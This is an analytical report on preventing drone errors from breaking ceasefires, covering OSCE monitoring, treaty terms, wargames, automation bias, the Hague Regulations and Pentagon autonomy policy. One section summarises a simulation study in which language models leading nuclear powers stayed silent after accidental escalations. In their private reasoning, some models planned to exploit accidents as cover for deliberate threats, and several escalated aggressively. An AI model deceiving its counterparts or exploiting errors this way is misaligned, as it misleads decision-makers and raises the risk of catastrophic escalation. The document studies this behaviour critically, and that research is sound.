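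For long-range drones, negotiators could require a delay before launch rather than distance between forces. Each side could store its drones without warheads or fuel at declared sites open to inspectors. A strike from a declared site would then take hours of visible preparation, and a crew that had not heard about the truce would have nothing ready to launch. This would rely on inspections and on-site verification, which have some statistical support. But drones are small and cheap, so a government could keep a few hundred in an undeclared warehouse.

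### What the OSCE's drones could see

Monitors can also use drones themselves. The OSCE mission combined camera drones with fixed cameras, satellite images and acoustic sensors, more than any ceasefire mission before it. It could use its drones to observe at night and in areas too dangerous for its staff or closed to them by the armed groups. In August 2018, one drone filmed lorries crossing between Russia and separatist-held Ukraine at night, on a dirt track with no border post.

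The drones were also easy targets. In October 2018 the mission lost a long-range drone while following a convoy near the same border, shortly after the drone had spotted an anti-aircraft missile system. France and Germany said the evidence pointed to Russia and the separatists. Jamming also often disrupted satellite navigation, and in April 2021 it kept a long-range drone from taking off. A crash after heavy jamming may look like a technical fault, which makes it somewhat harder to attribute. Charap and colleagues recommend that a future agreement treat interference with the monitors' sensors as a violation in itself, so that monitors would not have to prove what the jammer was trying to hide.

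Better sensors did not make the two sides obey the ceasefire. Verjee and Sticher blame the mission's practice of counting violations without naming who was responsible. The mission avoided direct accusations because it had to keep the approval of the states behind it, including Russia. Western governments then mostly condemned the separatists, while Russia and its allies emphasised Ukrainian violations. Violators were rarely condemned by their own supporters, whose criticism might have carried more weight.

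That failure matters even more with drones. After a drone hits a power station, the government rarely needs monitors to confirm the strike, but it does need to know who launched the drone and why it struck there. An acoustic sensor can't establish either from the sound of an explosion. Monitors would need radar tracks that reach back to the launch site and the right to examine wreckage. Charap and colleagues propose a centre that combines data from many sensors, because the front is about 3,300 km long and monitoring it at past ratios of peacekeepers to distance would take 330,000 people, which is impossible. They suggest using artificial intelligence to help interpret the data. A mistaken detection would then be another machine error, this time in the monitoring, so people should check any finding before the mission publishes it.

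### Rules for drones in ceasefire texts

The Minsk memorandum of September 2014 banned combat aircraft and foreign drones, except the OSCE's, from a zone at least 30 km wide along the front. Each side could still describe its own drones as domestic. In July 2020 negotiators agreed to a stricter ban on either side flying aircraft of any kind there. Recorded violations fell sharply for some months. In October 2021 Ukraine used a Turkish-made Bayraktar drone to destroy a howitzer that it said was shelling Ukrainian troops. The stricter ban had made drone flights easier to recognise as violations, but it did not prevent this deliberate strike.

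A flight ban simplifies the monitors' work because they don't have to decide what a drone was aiming at. Under the partial truce of March 2025, a drone over Ukraine or Russia could be heading for a permitted target or a protected energy site. That same month Ukraine proposed an air truce that would have covered missiles, bombs and long-range drones. Any long-range attack drone in the air would then have been a violation, and a single stray would have been easier to recognise as an isolated event than one among hundreds of permitted flights.

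A ban confined to a strip along the front would leave out the most likely kind of violation. According to *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mass drone salvos are likelier than tanks crossing a demilitarised zone. The paper therefore recommends extensive monitoring of the air, possibly an aerial policing mission, and stronger Ukrainian air defences. Air defences also let a victim respond to a stray drone without retaliating. An agreement should state that shooting down an incoming drone is not a violation. Otherwise, the defender may hesitate or be accused of breaking the truce.

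Staged start times can keep drones launched before a ceasefire from striking after it begins. If the text orders attacks to stop at midnight, it may be unclear whether the last drone must take off or land by then. Practitioners report a similar confusion over troop withdrawals, where one side reads the deadline as the time to start leaving and the other as the time to have left. An agreement could stop launches of the slowest long-range drones at noon, short-range drones at 23:00, and all fire at midnight. Twelve hours would be enough for a 1,500 km flight, even if a headwind stretched it to ten hours. But the side that relies more on long-range drones would have to stop first, so it may ask for something in return.

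Terms this detailed are hard to negotiate in a hurry. Charap and colleagues blame the flaws of the Minsk agreements partly on rushed talks conducted by political leaders rather than technical experts while fighting continued. Chatham House (2026) also warns that a rushed or badly designed ceasefire could make a permanent settlement harder to reach. Officials can draft launch deadlines and flight zones long before the parties are ready to sign.

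### Joint investigation and a waiting period

A joint commission is the best-supported ceasefire term for handling a suspected error. Russian and Ukrainian officers served together on one from 2015 to 2017. Verjee and Sticher want any new mission in Ukraine to include such a commission, so that the two militaries can contact each other directly about minor incidents without having to go through political leaders.

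For drones, the agreement would have to specify the evidence each side must give the commission. The side that was hit would seal off the site and let experts from both sides see the wreckage. The accused side would hand over launch records, the planned route and any flight data within a fixed time. Because these records would be required, a refusal to share them would be evidence of a deliberate attack. In the earlier invented example, receiving the logs cut suspicion of a deliberate attack from 32% to 11%, while a refusal would raise it to 65%. This requirement works poorly for drones that keep no logs, so the agreement might also require armies to keep launch records on the ground.

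Another term that Fortna studied makes each side responsible for any violation by its own forces. For drones, this could mean that the owner pays for the damage whatever the cause. The victim would receive compensation without having to prove intent, and the owner could admit a malfunction at a predictable cost. If an outside power has guaranteed the ceasefire by promising to act against serious violations, a mistaken strike could bring it into the conflict, so the promise should apply only after the commission has reported or the attacks have continued.

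A waiting period gives the investigators time. The measures of July 2020 came close to one, because they allowed return fire only on orders from the leadership and only after an attempt to settle the incident through a coordination mechanism had failed. In Lebanon in 2026, by contrast, General Zamir gave instructions to hit Hezbollah at once, without waiting for the government.

The peacetime cases suggest that a 72-hour wait would often be enough to find out whose drone it was. Romania identified the Galați drone from its parts within two days, and Ukraine confirmed within three that the drones in Latvia were its own. The wait might not be long enough to find out why the drone went there, since Romania still had no confirmed explanation for the change of course. During a ceasefire, investigators might also have to work under fire or wait for permission to cross the line.

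With a waiting period, a deliberate violator knows how long it can attack without a response. Negotiators could reduce this risk by applying the wait only to isolated strikes and ending it if another strike follows within a week. If the drones of a side that wants peace cause an average of 0.1 mistaken strikes a week, each independent of the others, two or more would occur in only about one week in 200, so the rule would seldom end the wait by mistake. The rule would fail if several drones shared a fault and struck on the same night. The agreement could therefore count all strikes from one night as a single incident until the commission has examined the wreckage, but a government facing a large salvo would probably not accept that without a limit on the number of drones.

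## Experiments: how people and AI models respond to machine incidents

A waiting period after a suspected error is useful only if the leaders of the country that was hit are willing to wait. Past incidents can't show how willing they are, because any two incidents differ in several ways at once. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The crew may explain the difference, but the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey within weeks. An experimenter can give two groups the same crisis and change only whether the aircraft has a crew.

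### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg made this comparison with 28 people who had military experience, about half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones. He held the games at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017, according to his earlier article *Game of Drones* (2019). He randomly assigned the players to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander.

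In the scenario, the fictional country of Dakastan, an American ally, was in a border dispute with its fictional rival Katunia. Katunian forces used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunian territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died.

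| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a recovery mission into Katunia | 1, only if it was easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Expressed a wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Lin-Greenberg does no statistics on so few games, but we can estimate how likely the top row would be by chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group is 1 in 35.

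Lin-Greenberg calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint" and offers an instrumental and an emotional explanation. The instrumental one concerns the purpose of retaliation. Planners who have lost something cheap and replaceable see less need to destroy the weapon that hit it. The emotional one is that a death causes anger, and angry people accept more risk to get even. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill, while an Army colonel among those who had lost a crew said the gloves were off.

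The drone teams still wanted to respond. One planned to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions, and escort later drones with fighters. It also threatened to use force if Katunia fired again. Other teams proposed a show of force or a higher alert for American forces in the region. They worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would make the United States look weak and invite an attack on a crewed aircraft next. A second lost drone might therefore have drawn a harsher response than the first. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could weaken restraint, especially in a country with few drones.

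The teams that had lost a crew also set limits on their retaliation. On one team, a cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position first and strike only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. His teammates overruled him, but they settled on destroying a single missile launcher, using an aircraft that would stay in friendly airspace. Another team chose to hit hangars because fewer people were likely to be inside. The players wanted a response that Katunia would see as proportionate, but nobody played Katunia, so the games can't show whether they found one.

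The crewed aircraft cost about four times as much as the drone, and four Americans died in it, so the comparison combined several effects. Lin-Greenberg separated some of these effects in a survey of 158 American military officers, who read a similar story and chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. The pilot of the crewed aircraft died in some versions and was captured or rescued in others. On average, the officers chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with the versions in which the pilot survived, so deaths were not the only reason for the difference.

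The evidence is better for the direction of the effect than for its size. Even if half of all such teams would recommend strikes after losing a drone, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of four teams did. All the players and officers were American, and leaders who face voters may weigh a loss differently. The players also knew that a rash decision would kill no one, which may have made them bolder than in a real crisis.

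### When the drone kills people on the other side

These results provide little evidence about the most dangerous kind of machine error, in which the drone's owner loses only a machine but the other side loses people. By Lin-Greenberg's reasoning, the deaths should anger the other side and give it a practical reason to prevent another strike. The three teams that lost a crew are therefore a better guide to its response than the four that lost a drone, and all three recommended military action.

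Even that comparison is imperfect, because Katunia fired its missile on purpose and Lin-Greenberg varied the aircraft but not the intent behind the attack. The games didn't test whether those teams would have held back if Katunia had called the shot a malfunction or offered radar records to prove it. A team that wants to stop further attacks might have less reason to bomb a missile site if it believes the crew has already shut the site down, though bombing it would also protect against another malfunction.

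In his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg extends the argument to drones that carry out attacks. He argues that drones make states use force more often, but that the resulting operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts. One reason he gives is that a drone attack offends the target's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft. This might soften the reaction to a stray drone that damages a warehouse. It seems less likely to prevent escalation when the drone kills people, and the victims' relatives may find a mistaken killing by a machine more insulting.

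Remote-controlled restraint is most useful for the opposite problem, in which a defender shoots down a drone that has strayed across a border or a ceasefire line. The owner loses a machine that it may not have meant to send there, and the games suggest that it would probably protest or make a show of force rather than strike back. An air defence crew can therefore destroy a stray drone with little fear of restarting the war, which supports writing permission to do so into a ceasefire text. The same applies if a defence system shoots down the other side's reconnaissance drone by mistake, since nobody dies then either.

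Lin-Greenberg reports that this restraint may make leaders readier to shoot down a rival's drones because they expect no retaliation, and that another of his wargames demonstrated this. In his earlier article, he writes that governments may also send drones into a rival's airspace more often because the risk of escalation is lower. More flights create more opportunities for error, so even if each drone flight is safer than a crewed one, a government could increase the total risk by ordering ten times as many.

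### A wargame in which speed led to escalation

The drone teams had half an hour to think, during which nothing happened. Autonomous systems may not allow such a pause. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, used a wargame to examine how deterrence might work when machines make some of the decisions. They report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game.

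The finding comes from one wargame, so it shows that such escalation can happen but not how often. The same systems might not have led to escalation with other players or a different opening incident. A faster machine could also make accidental escalation more likely by firing before its owner can stop it.

The players also signaled resolve and commitment during the conflict by changing how much autonomy their systems had, as Panter's argument about vessels beyond recall predicts. Such signals make a truce harder. If a higher autonomy setting signals resolve, lowering it may look like weakness, and the side that lowers it first may fear that the other will take advantage. An agreement for both sides to lower their settings at the same hour would reduce that fear, although neither could easily see the other's settings.

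Leys imagined a scenario in which South Korea would trust an American commitment less if robots replaced soldiers on its border. In RAND's wargame, replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment, although crewed systems still seemed better for deterrence. This result gives some reason to doubt Leys's assumption about allies, but one game can't refute it.

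Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, particularly signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. This matters more for a ceasefire than for deterrence in general, because an army may turn off its radars or fly its drones home to signal restraint, and software that looks for threats may record only that it has fewer targets. Wong and colleagues also recommend studying past cases in which automated weapons attacked friendly forces or civilians, such as the Patriot shootings of 2003. Such studies would add real incidents to a debate that is still largely theoretical. *Algorithmic Stability*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, surveys fears that include "flash wars" and planners who rely on recommendations they cannot inspect.

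### An officer in front of a false alarm

People can slow a fast system down if they are willing to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn studied this willingness in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI system. The researchers looked at who changed their answers to match the advice.

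People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public looking at pictures in safety, so their answers can't show how often trained officers would make mistakes. Soldiers practise identification and have procedures for checking it, but they also work under time pressure and may face punishment for missing a real attack. If the pattern carries over, the officers most at risk of error would be those who have taken a short course on a new system and heard mainly about its successes. Training that covers the system's known failures might help more than general lessons about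 AI. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had not learned about a known fault in their system.

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand, which the machine does not measure. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 nights without an attack. An officer who hears "99%" might conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real, without considering how likely an attack was. The table gives the correct probabilities that an alarm is real, and shows how they change if a second, independent sensor with the same accuracy detects nothing.

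| Chance of an attack that night | After one alarm | If the second sensor is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

An officer who accepts an alarm in a calm period is probably wrong, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. The same alarm is far more likely to be real in a dangerous week, when an officer who has learned from months of false alarms to ignore the system could miss an attack. Simply teaching crews to distrust machines would therefore be a poor remedy for automation bias.

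The last column suggests a better approach, which is to check a second sensor. Even in the dangerous week, a second sensor that detects nothing lowers the probability from 91% to 9%. During the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers called the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none of them had detected a missile. The check works only if the second source is independent. Two screens that draw on the same faulty data will show the same error, and an officer who sees both may become more confident in it.

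During a ceasefire, an officer may have to judge a single drone on a radar screen rather than a missile attack. Waiting is usually less risky in this case, because one drone can't destroy an army's ability to respond. A rule could let crews shoot down the drone immediately but require confirmation from a second source before anyone returns fire. This would protect against a false alarm without leaving the troops exposed.

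### How Payne's accidents worked

An AI system could also advise the leaders who interpret an incident. Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes two studies from 2024. He reports that Rivera and colleagues found several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and that Lamparth and colleagues found models considerably more aggressive than national security experts. Payne, of King's College London, objects that such studies usually involved single decisions or simple payoffs. He built a longer game in which two models could acquire reputations.

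He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models, or two copies of the same one, led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, and a threat to overthrow one side's government.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and forecast its opponent's next move. It then declared an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the declared intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

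Accidents could occur only when a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or higher. Depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, the program then had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of raising the action by one to three steps. The program notified the affected model that the extra escalation was unintended, but showed its opponent only the harsher action. The affected model could explain the accident in a public statement or leave it unexplained.

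Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The high number mostly reflects Payne's rules. The games averaged at least 13 actions at the nuclear level, and if each action had a 10% risk of an accident, about three-quarters of such games would have at least one. After an accident, none of the models told its opponent that the escalation had been unintended, although Payne's prompts invited them to consider doing so.

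Some models planned to exploit an accident instead. In one game, Claude wrote in its private reasoning that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, since the opponent would take both as part of a plan. In another, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, which would help it keep territory. Schelling's idea that a reputation for recklessness can be an advantage appeared repeatedly in the models' explanations.

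Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias" and did not consider that a malfunction might be the cause. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

The accidents also produced two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and the program raised it by one step. In the other, it had chosen battlefield nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and a three-step accident turned them into an attack on cities. A three-step accident is far more serious near the top of the ladder, where it can't be undone, than after a diplomatic protest, where it would only cause embarrassment.

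### Why the result may not carry over to governments

Payne's interpretation of the models' suspicion is open to question, because suspicion was often justified. The published rates imply that models' actions went well beyond their declared intentions roughly 105 times across the tournament. Even if all 46 accidents were among these cases, more than half would have been deliberate. A model that had to give a single answer was therefore right to guess that its opponent had acted deliberately. The mistake was to ignore the possibility of an accident, since an adviser who put that chance at 40% would have recommended a very different reply from one who put it at zero.

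The prompts also encouraged suspicion. One side's briefing described the opposing leader as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk. Payne also gave the models a lasting record of occasions when an opponent's nuclear-level action had far exceeded its declared intention, under a heading that called them significant past deceptions. A large accident would have qualified for this record, so the program may have presented some accidents to the opponent as deceptions. It would be worth repeating the games with a neutral heading, such as "differences between statement and action", before blaming the models for the whole error.

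The scoring gave neither side much reason to admit an accident. One side's gain was the other's loss, and the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory. Every game produced a winner, and no score rewarded keeping the peace. A side that admitted an accident would have lost the advantage of looking dangerous. Its opponent also couldn't have checked the claim, because there were no wreckage, flight records or outside investigators. Governments that both want a truce to last face different incentives, and a government that can hand over evidence has more to gain from being honest.

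Real governments have sometimes admitted responsibility for machine incidents. India admitted to its stray BrahMos missile within two days, and Ukraine apologised to Estonia within hours of a drone incursion. Senior Pakistani officers initially took the BrahMos for a test that had gone wrong, a more charitable guess than the models made. But in the ceasefire incidents of 2025 and 2026, governments nearly always denied responsibility or blamed somebody else. Their denials resemble the models' silence, and the reason may be similar, since admitting an error is sure to do some harm and may not help. However, some of those governments may have had no error to admit.

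Payne's simulation also had no equivalent of a stray drone that hits the wrong building while both sides are trying to keep the fighting small. Accidents could not happen during artillery exchanges, border incursions or limited air strikes, because these were all below the level at which accidents began. The simulation had no ceasefires either. One of the 30 actions was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, but no model ever chose it or any of the other seven conciliatory options.

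GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories, so he can't attribute the whole change to the deadline. If time pressure was the cause, testing an AI military adviser only in open-ended exercises would make it look safer than it is. A truce that expires on a fixed date puts similar pressure on whoever is losing when it ends.

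The 46 accidents are a smaller sample than they seem because they all came from three models, and a single habit acquired in training could explain every time one model stayed silent. Newer models have since replaced these three, as Payne expected, and may behave differently. He also points out that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about many of his findings.

The most practical lesson is about AI that prepares information for people. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, although nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear war. If a model's summary for a minister describes an overnight drone strike as the latest in a series of deceptions, the minister may never learn that a malfunction was possible. An army could require every such summary to give the evidence for an accident alongside the evidence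 for intent, and could test the software on past incidents with known outcomes, such as the BrahMos launch.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tested a drone strike during a ceasefire that one side blamed on a malfunction, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Lin-Greenberg's players knew who had attacked them and had no reason to suspect an error. Horowitz and Kahn's participants judged what an aircraft was but did not decide whether to go to war over it. Payne's models had accidents during a nuclear crisis rather than during a period of peace.

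A survey of officers and civilian officials could fill part of the gap at modest cost. Participants would read that a drone had hit a barracks on the third day of a truce, killing either nobody or twelve soldiers. The drone's owner would say nothing, claim a malfunction, or claim a malfunction and hand over its flight logs within a day. Participants would then choose between retaliating, waiting 72 hours for an investigation, and protesting. This would test whether evidence of an error reduces the wish to retaliate, and whether it still does so after people have died.

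The sample would need to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of participants favoured retaliation after a bare claim of malfunction, and 25% did after also seeing flight logs. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 150 people in each group. That is nearly as many as in Lin-Greenberg's whole survey, and testing all three kinds of explanation would require about 450. It is hard to recruit that many officials with relevant experience, but researchers could run the same survey in several countries and combine the answers.

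A survey can't show whether the drone's owner would admit the error. To test that, researchers could run a wargame with two human teams and tell only one that its drone had malfunctioned. That team would decide whether to admit the error, how quickly, and with what proof, and the other would decide whether to believe it. The scoring should let both teams do better by keeping the truce than by breaking it, which Payne's scoring did not allow. Playing the same game with AI models would then show whether their silence in Payne's game came from the models or from the rules.

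## Rules and agreements between states

A government deciding whether to admit its own error or forgive another state's must also consider what it has promised and what the law lets the other side do. Most of the relevant rules predate attack drones and were written with soldiers, pilots and ships' captains in mind.

### The Hague Regulations on armistices

The Hague Regulations, annexed to the *Convention (IV) respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), contain six articles on the armistice, the older word for an agreed ceasefire. In the convention's preamble, the signatories wrote of wars caused by "events which their care was unable to avert", so they at least accepted that a war might begin without anyone planning it.

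| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 36 | An armistice suspends fighting by mutual agreement. If it has no end date, either side may resume after giving the warning that the terms require |
| 37 | An armistice may be general, or local to certain troops and a certain area |
| 38 | The authorities and the troops must receive official notice in good time. Fighting stops on notification or on the date fixed |
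| 39 | The parties settle what contact there may be with and between the inhabitants of the war zone |
| 40 | A serious violation by one party lets the other denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once |
| 41 | A violation by private persons acting on their own initiative only lets the injured side demand their punishment or, if necessary, compensation |

Article 38 requires each state to get the ceasefire order to its own troops. Hegseth's suggestion in April 2026 that Iran's remote units had not heard about the truce gave Iran a political excuse but would have been a poor legal defence. The article sets no minimum notice period. In Korea in 1953, delegates signed the armistice at ten in the morning and it took effect at ten in the evening, giving both armies twelve hours to tell their troops.

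A strike that a drone carries out without orders from anyone doesn't clearly fall under either Article 40 or Article 41. The rationale for Article 41, that a truce should survive a breach no one in authority chose, also applies to a malfunction. But private persons act outside an army's control, whereas the army bought, tested and launched the drone. Article 3 of the convention also makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. And if an army could deny responsibility for every malfunction, it would have less reason to buy drones that it can recall.

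The strike is probably best read as the state's own violation, with the dispute being about whether it is serious. The regulations don't define "serious". A single error that the owner admits and corrects seems a weak reason to end a truce. Five errors in a week by a type of drone that the owner refuses to ground would be a strong reason, even if all five were malfunctions, because the owner chose to keep flying it.

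The owner might also plead force majeure. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the plea excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The usual example is a storm that blows a military aircraft over a border. The plea fails if the state had accepted the risk. Jamming is so common near the front in Ukraine that neither side could easily call it unforeseen.

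Since 1945 the UN Charter has also restricted what the injured side may do. Some lawyers argue that a general armistice now ends the war, so a state needs a new right of self-defence before it fights again, even if Article 40 of the Hague Regulations would let it resume fighting. The Security Council took a similar view in 1951, when Egypt was still stopping ships bound for Israel more than two years after the two countries had signed an armistice. Other lawyers still treat a ceasefire as a pause in the war. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's violations of the 1991 ceasefire terms had revived an earlier authorisation to use force, but many governments disagreed.

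### When a mistaken strike counts as an armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs" but doesn't define an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force qualify, and that a mere frontier incident does not. The judges evidently thought that motive could matter too, because they found it hard to classify some incursions from Nicaragua into its neighbours when they knew so little about the circumstances and possible motives.

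The court's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms* is more relevant to drones. American forces had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters and a mine damaged an American frigate. The court was not satisfied that Iran was responsible for either. It added that the missile, fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that tanker and had been programmed just to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. Read broadly, the judgment means that a state suffers an armed attack only if somebody meant to attack it. The Geran-2 strike on the apartment block in Galați would then not be an armed attack on Romania, since Russia had launched the drone against Ukraine.

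William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, objected in 2004 that a victim should not have to prove whom the attacker intended to hit before defending itself. He had a practical point, because a government under fire can't wait to establish the attacker's motives. But if intent isn't required, one software fault that killed enough people could give the victim a legal right to go to war.

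Both sides of this dispute also accept that self-defence must be necessary, and this condition settles many cases. Force must serve to stop an attack or prevent the next one. A drone that has already exploded cannot be stopped, so an airstrike the following day is lawful only if more attacks are likely. If the drone's owner grounds every drone of that type and explains the fault, the victim has a much weaker legal case for retaliating. If the strikes continue, the victim may use force against the launch sites, even if the strikes were unintended. A state may also stop a stray drone in its own airspace without first establishing its owner's intent.

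The law is less clear when the defender makes the mistake. The United States claimed self-defence after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the judges ruled on whether an honest mistake excuses a state. Courts are also too slow to restrain leaders in a crisis. The *Oil Platforms* judgment came 15 years after the last attack it concerned.

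### Agreements on incidents at sea and in the air

Governments have relied more on narrow agreements between armed forces, which set out how officers should behave near each other and whom they should call when something goes wrong.

| Agreement | Main duties | Does it cover drones? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Keep clear of the other side's ships, don't simulate attacks on them, give notice of dangerous exercises, meet every year | No. It defines aircraft as manned |
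| US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, 1989 | Avoid straying into the other's territory, harmful use of lasers, and interference with command networks; settle incidents without force | Probably. It covers military aircraft in general |
| India-Pakistan army hotline, 1971 | Regular and emergency calls between the heads of military operations | The two officers can discuss any incident |
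| India-Pakistan airspace agreement, 1991 | Keep combat aircraft 10 km from the border; investigate accidental violations and report them promptly | Unclear. It doesn't mention them |
| India-Pakistan missile-test agreement, 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | No. It leaves out cruise missiles too |

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other so closely that ships collided. Two Soviet warships scraped the destroyer USS Walker on successive days in May 1967. Dangerous encounters became less common after the agreement, and naval officers attributed much of the decline to its annual meetings, where they went through each complaint in private. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, so the agreement was not the only cause. But the meetings continued after the Soviet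 invasion of Afghanistan had ruined those relations.

In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The agreement applied to the high seas. The exclusion of drones is a similar gap, and it mattered in March 2023. According to the United States, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The two defence ministers discussed it by telephone the next day.

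The 1989 agreement covers entry into the other side's territory through force majeure or "unintentional actions", which describes a lost drone well. But its procedures depend on commanders and crews talking by radio. Only a drone's operators can answer radio calls to it, and only while their link to it works. The Soviet Union broke up less than two years after the agreement took effect, and there is little public evidence of how it worked in practice.

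India and Pakistan have generally kept notifying each other of ballistic missile tests even when other contacts had broken down. Their arrangements did not cover the stray BrahMos of 2022, because it was a cruise missile and was not being tested. India also apparently did not use the hotline, although it had a duty to report the violation. The same hotline helped to stop the fighting in May 2025, probably because both governments wanted the call then, whereas a call in 2022 would have embarrassed India.

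In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules of behaviour for uncrewed aircraft and vessels and give states a way to discuss incidents afterwards. They expect states would sometimes gain from disclosing how their machines behave, since a rival can't avoid provoking a machine's response if it doesn't know what triggers it.

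Such rules are harder to write for machines than for crews. A captain can follow an instruction to stay at a reasonable distance, but a programmer needs an exact distance, and exceptions for fog, damage and rescue work. If two navies agreed that armed drone boats would hold fire unless another vessel came within 500 metres, an enemy could safely shadow them at 600. Neither navy could easily check the other's software, but after a shooting it could compare the distance on its radar with the agreed one. The annual meetings under the 1972 agreement would suit that kind of checking. A more modest start would be an agreement to extend the existing rules and meetings to drones.

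### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

States can also limit errors through rules for their own forces. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American policy on weapons that select targets themselves. One of its stated purposes is to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

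The directive's most useful requirement for a ceasefire is that developers test a weapon enough to be confident that it will complete its attacks within the period and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or request an operator's input before continuing. A weapon built and used to that standard would not attack a day into a truce if the commander had set the period with the truce in mind. The directive also adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which people must be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

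Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for defensive systems is understandable because a review could delay a missile defence, but it covers Patriot and Aegis, which account for some of the worst errors on record. These defensive systems must still meet the testing requirements. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones, so it wouldn't cover a surveillance drone that strayed over a border.

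Its central standard is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. In the article's example of the trouble this can cause, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander's original decision covers the strike if the swarm does so and hits something else.

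Just Security also describes drones that can carry out a whole attack alone, although their operators' policy is to use them only with human approval. Such a policy may work well, but a neighbouring state can't see it and, after a strike, would have only the owner's word that a human had to approve each target.

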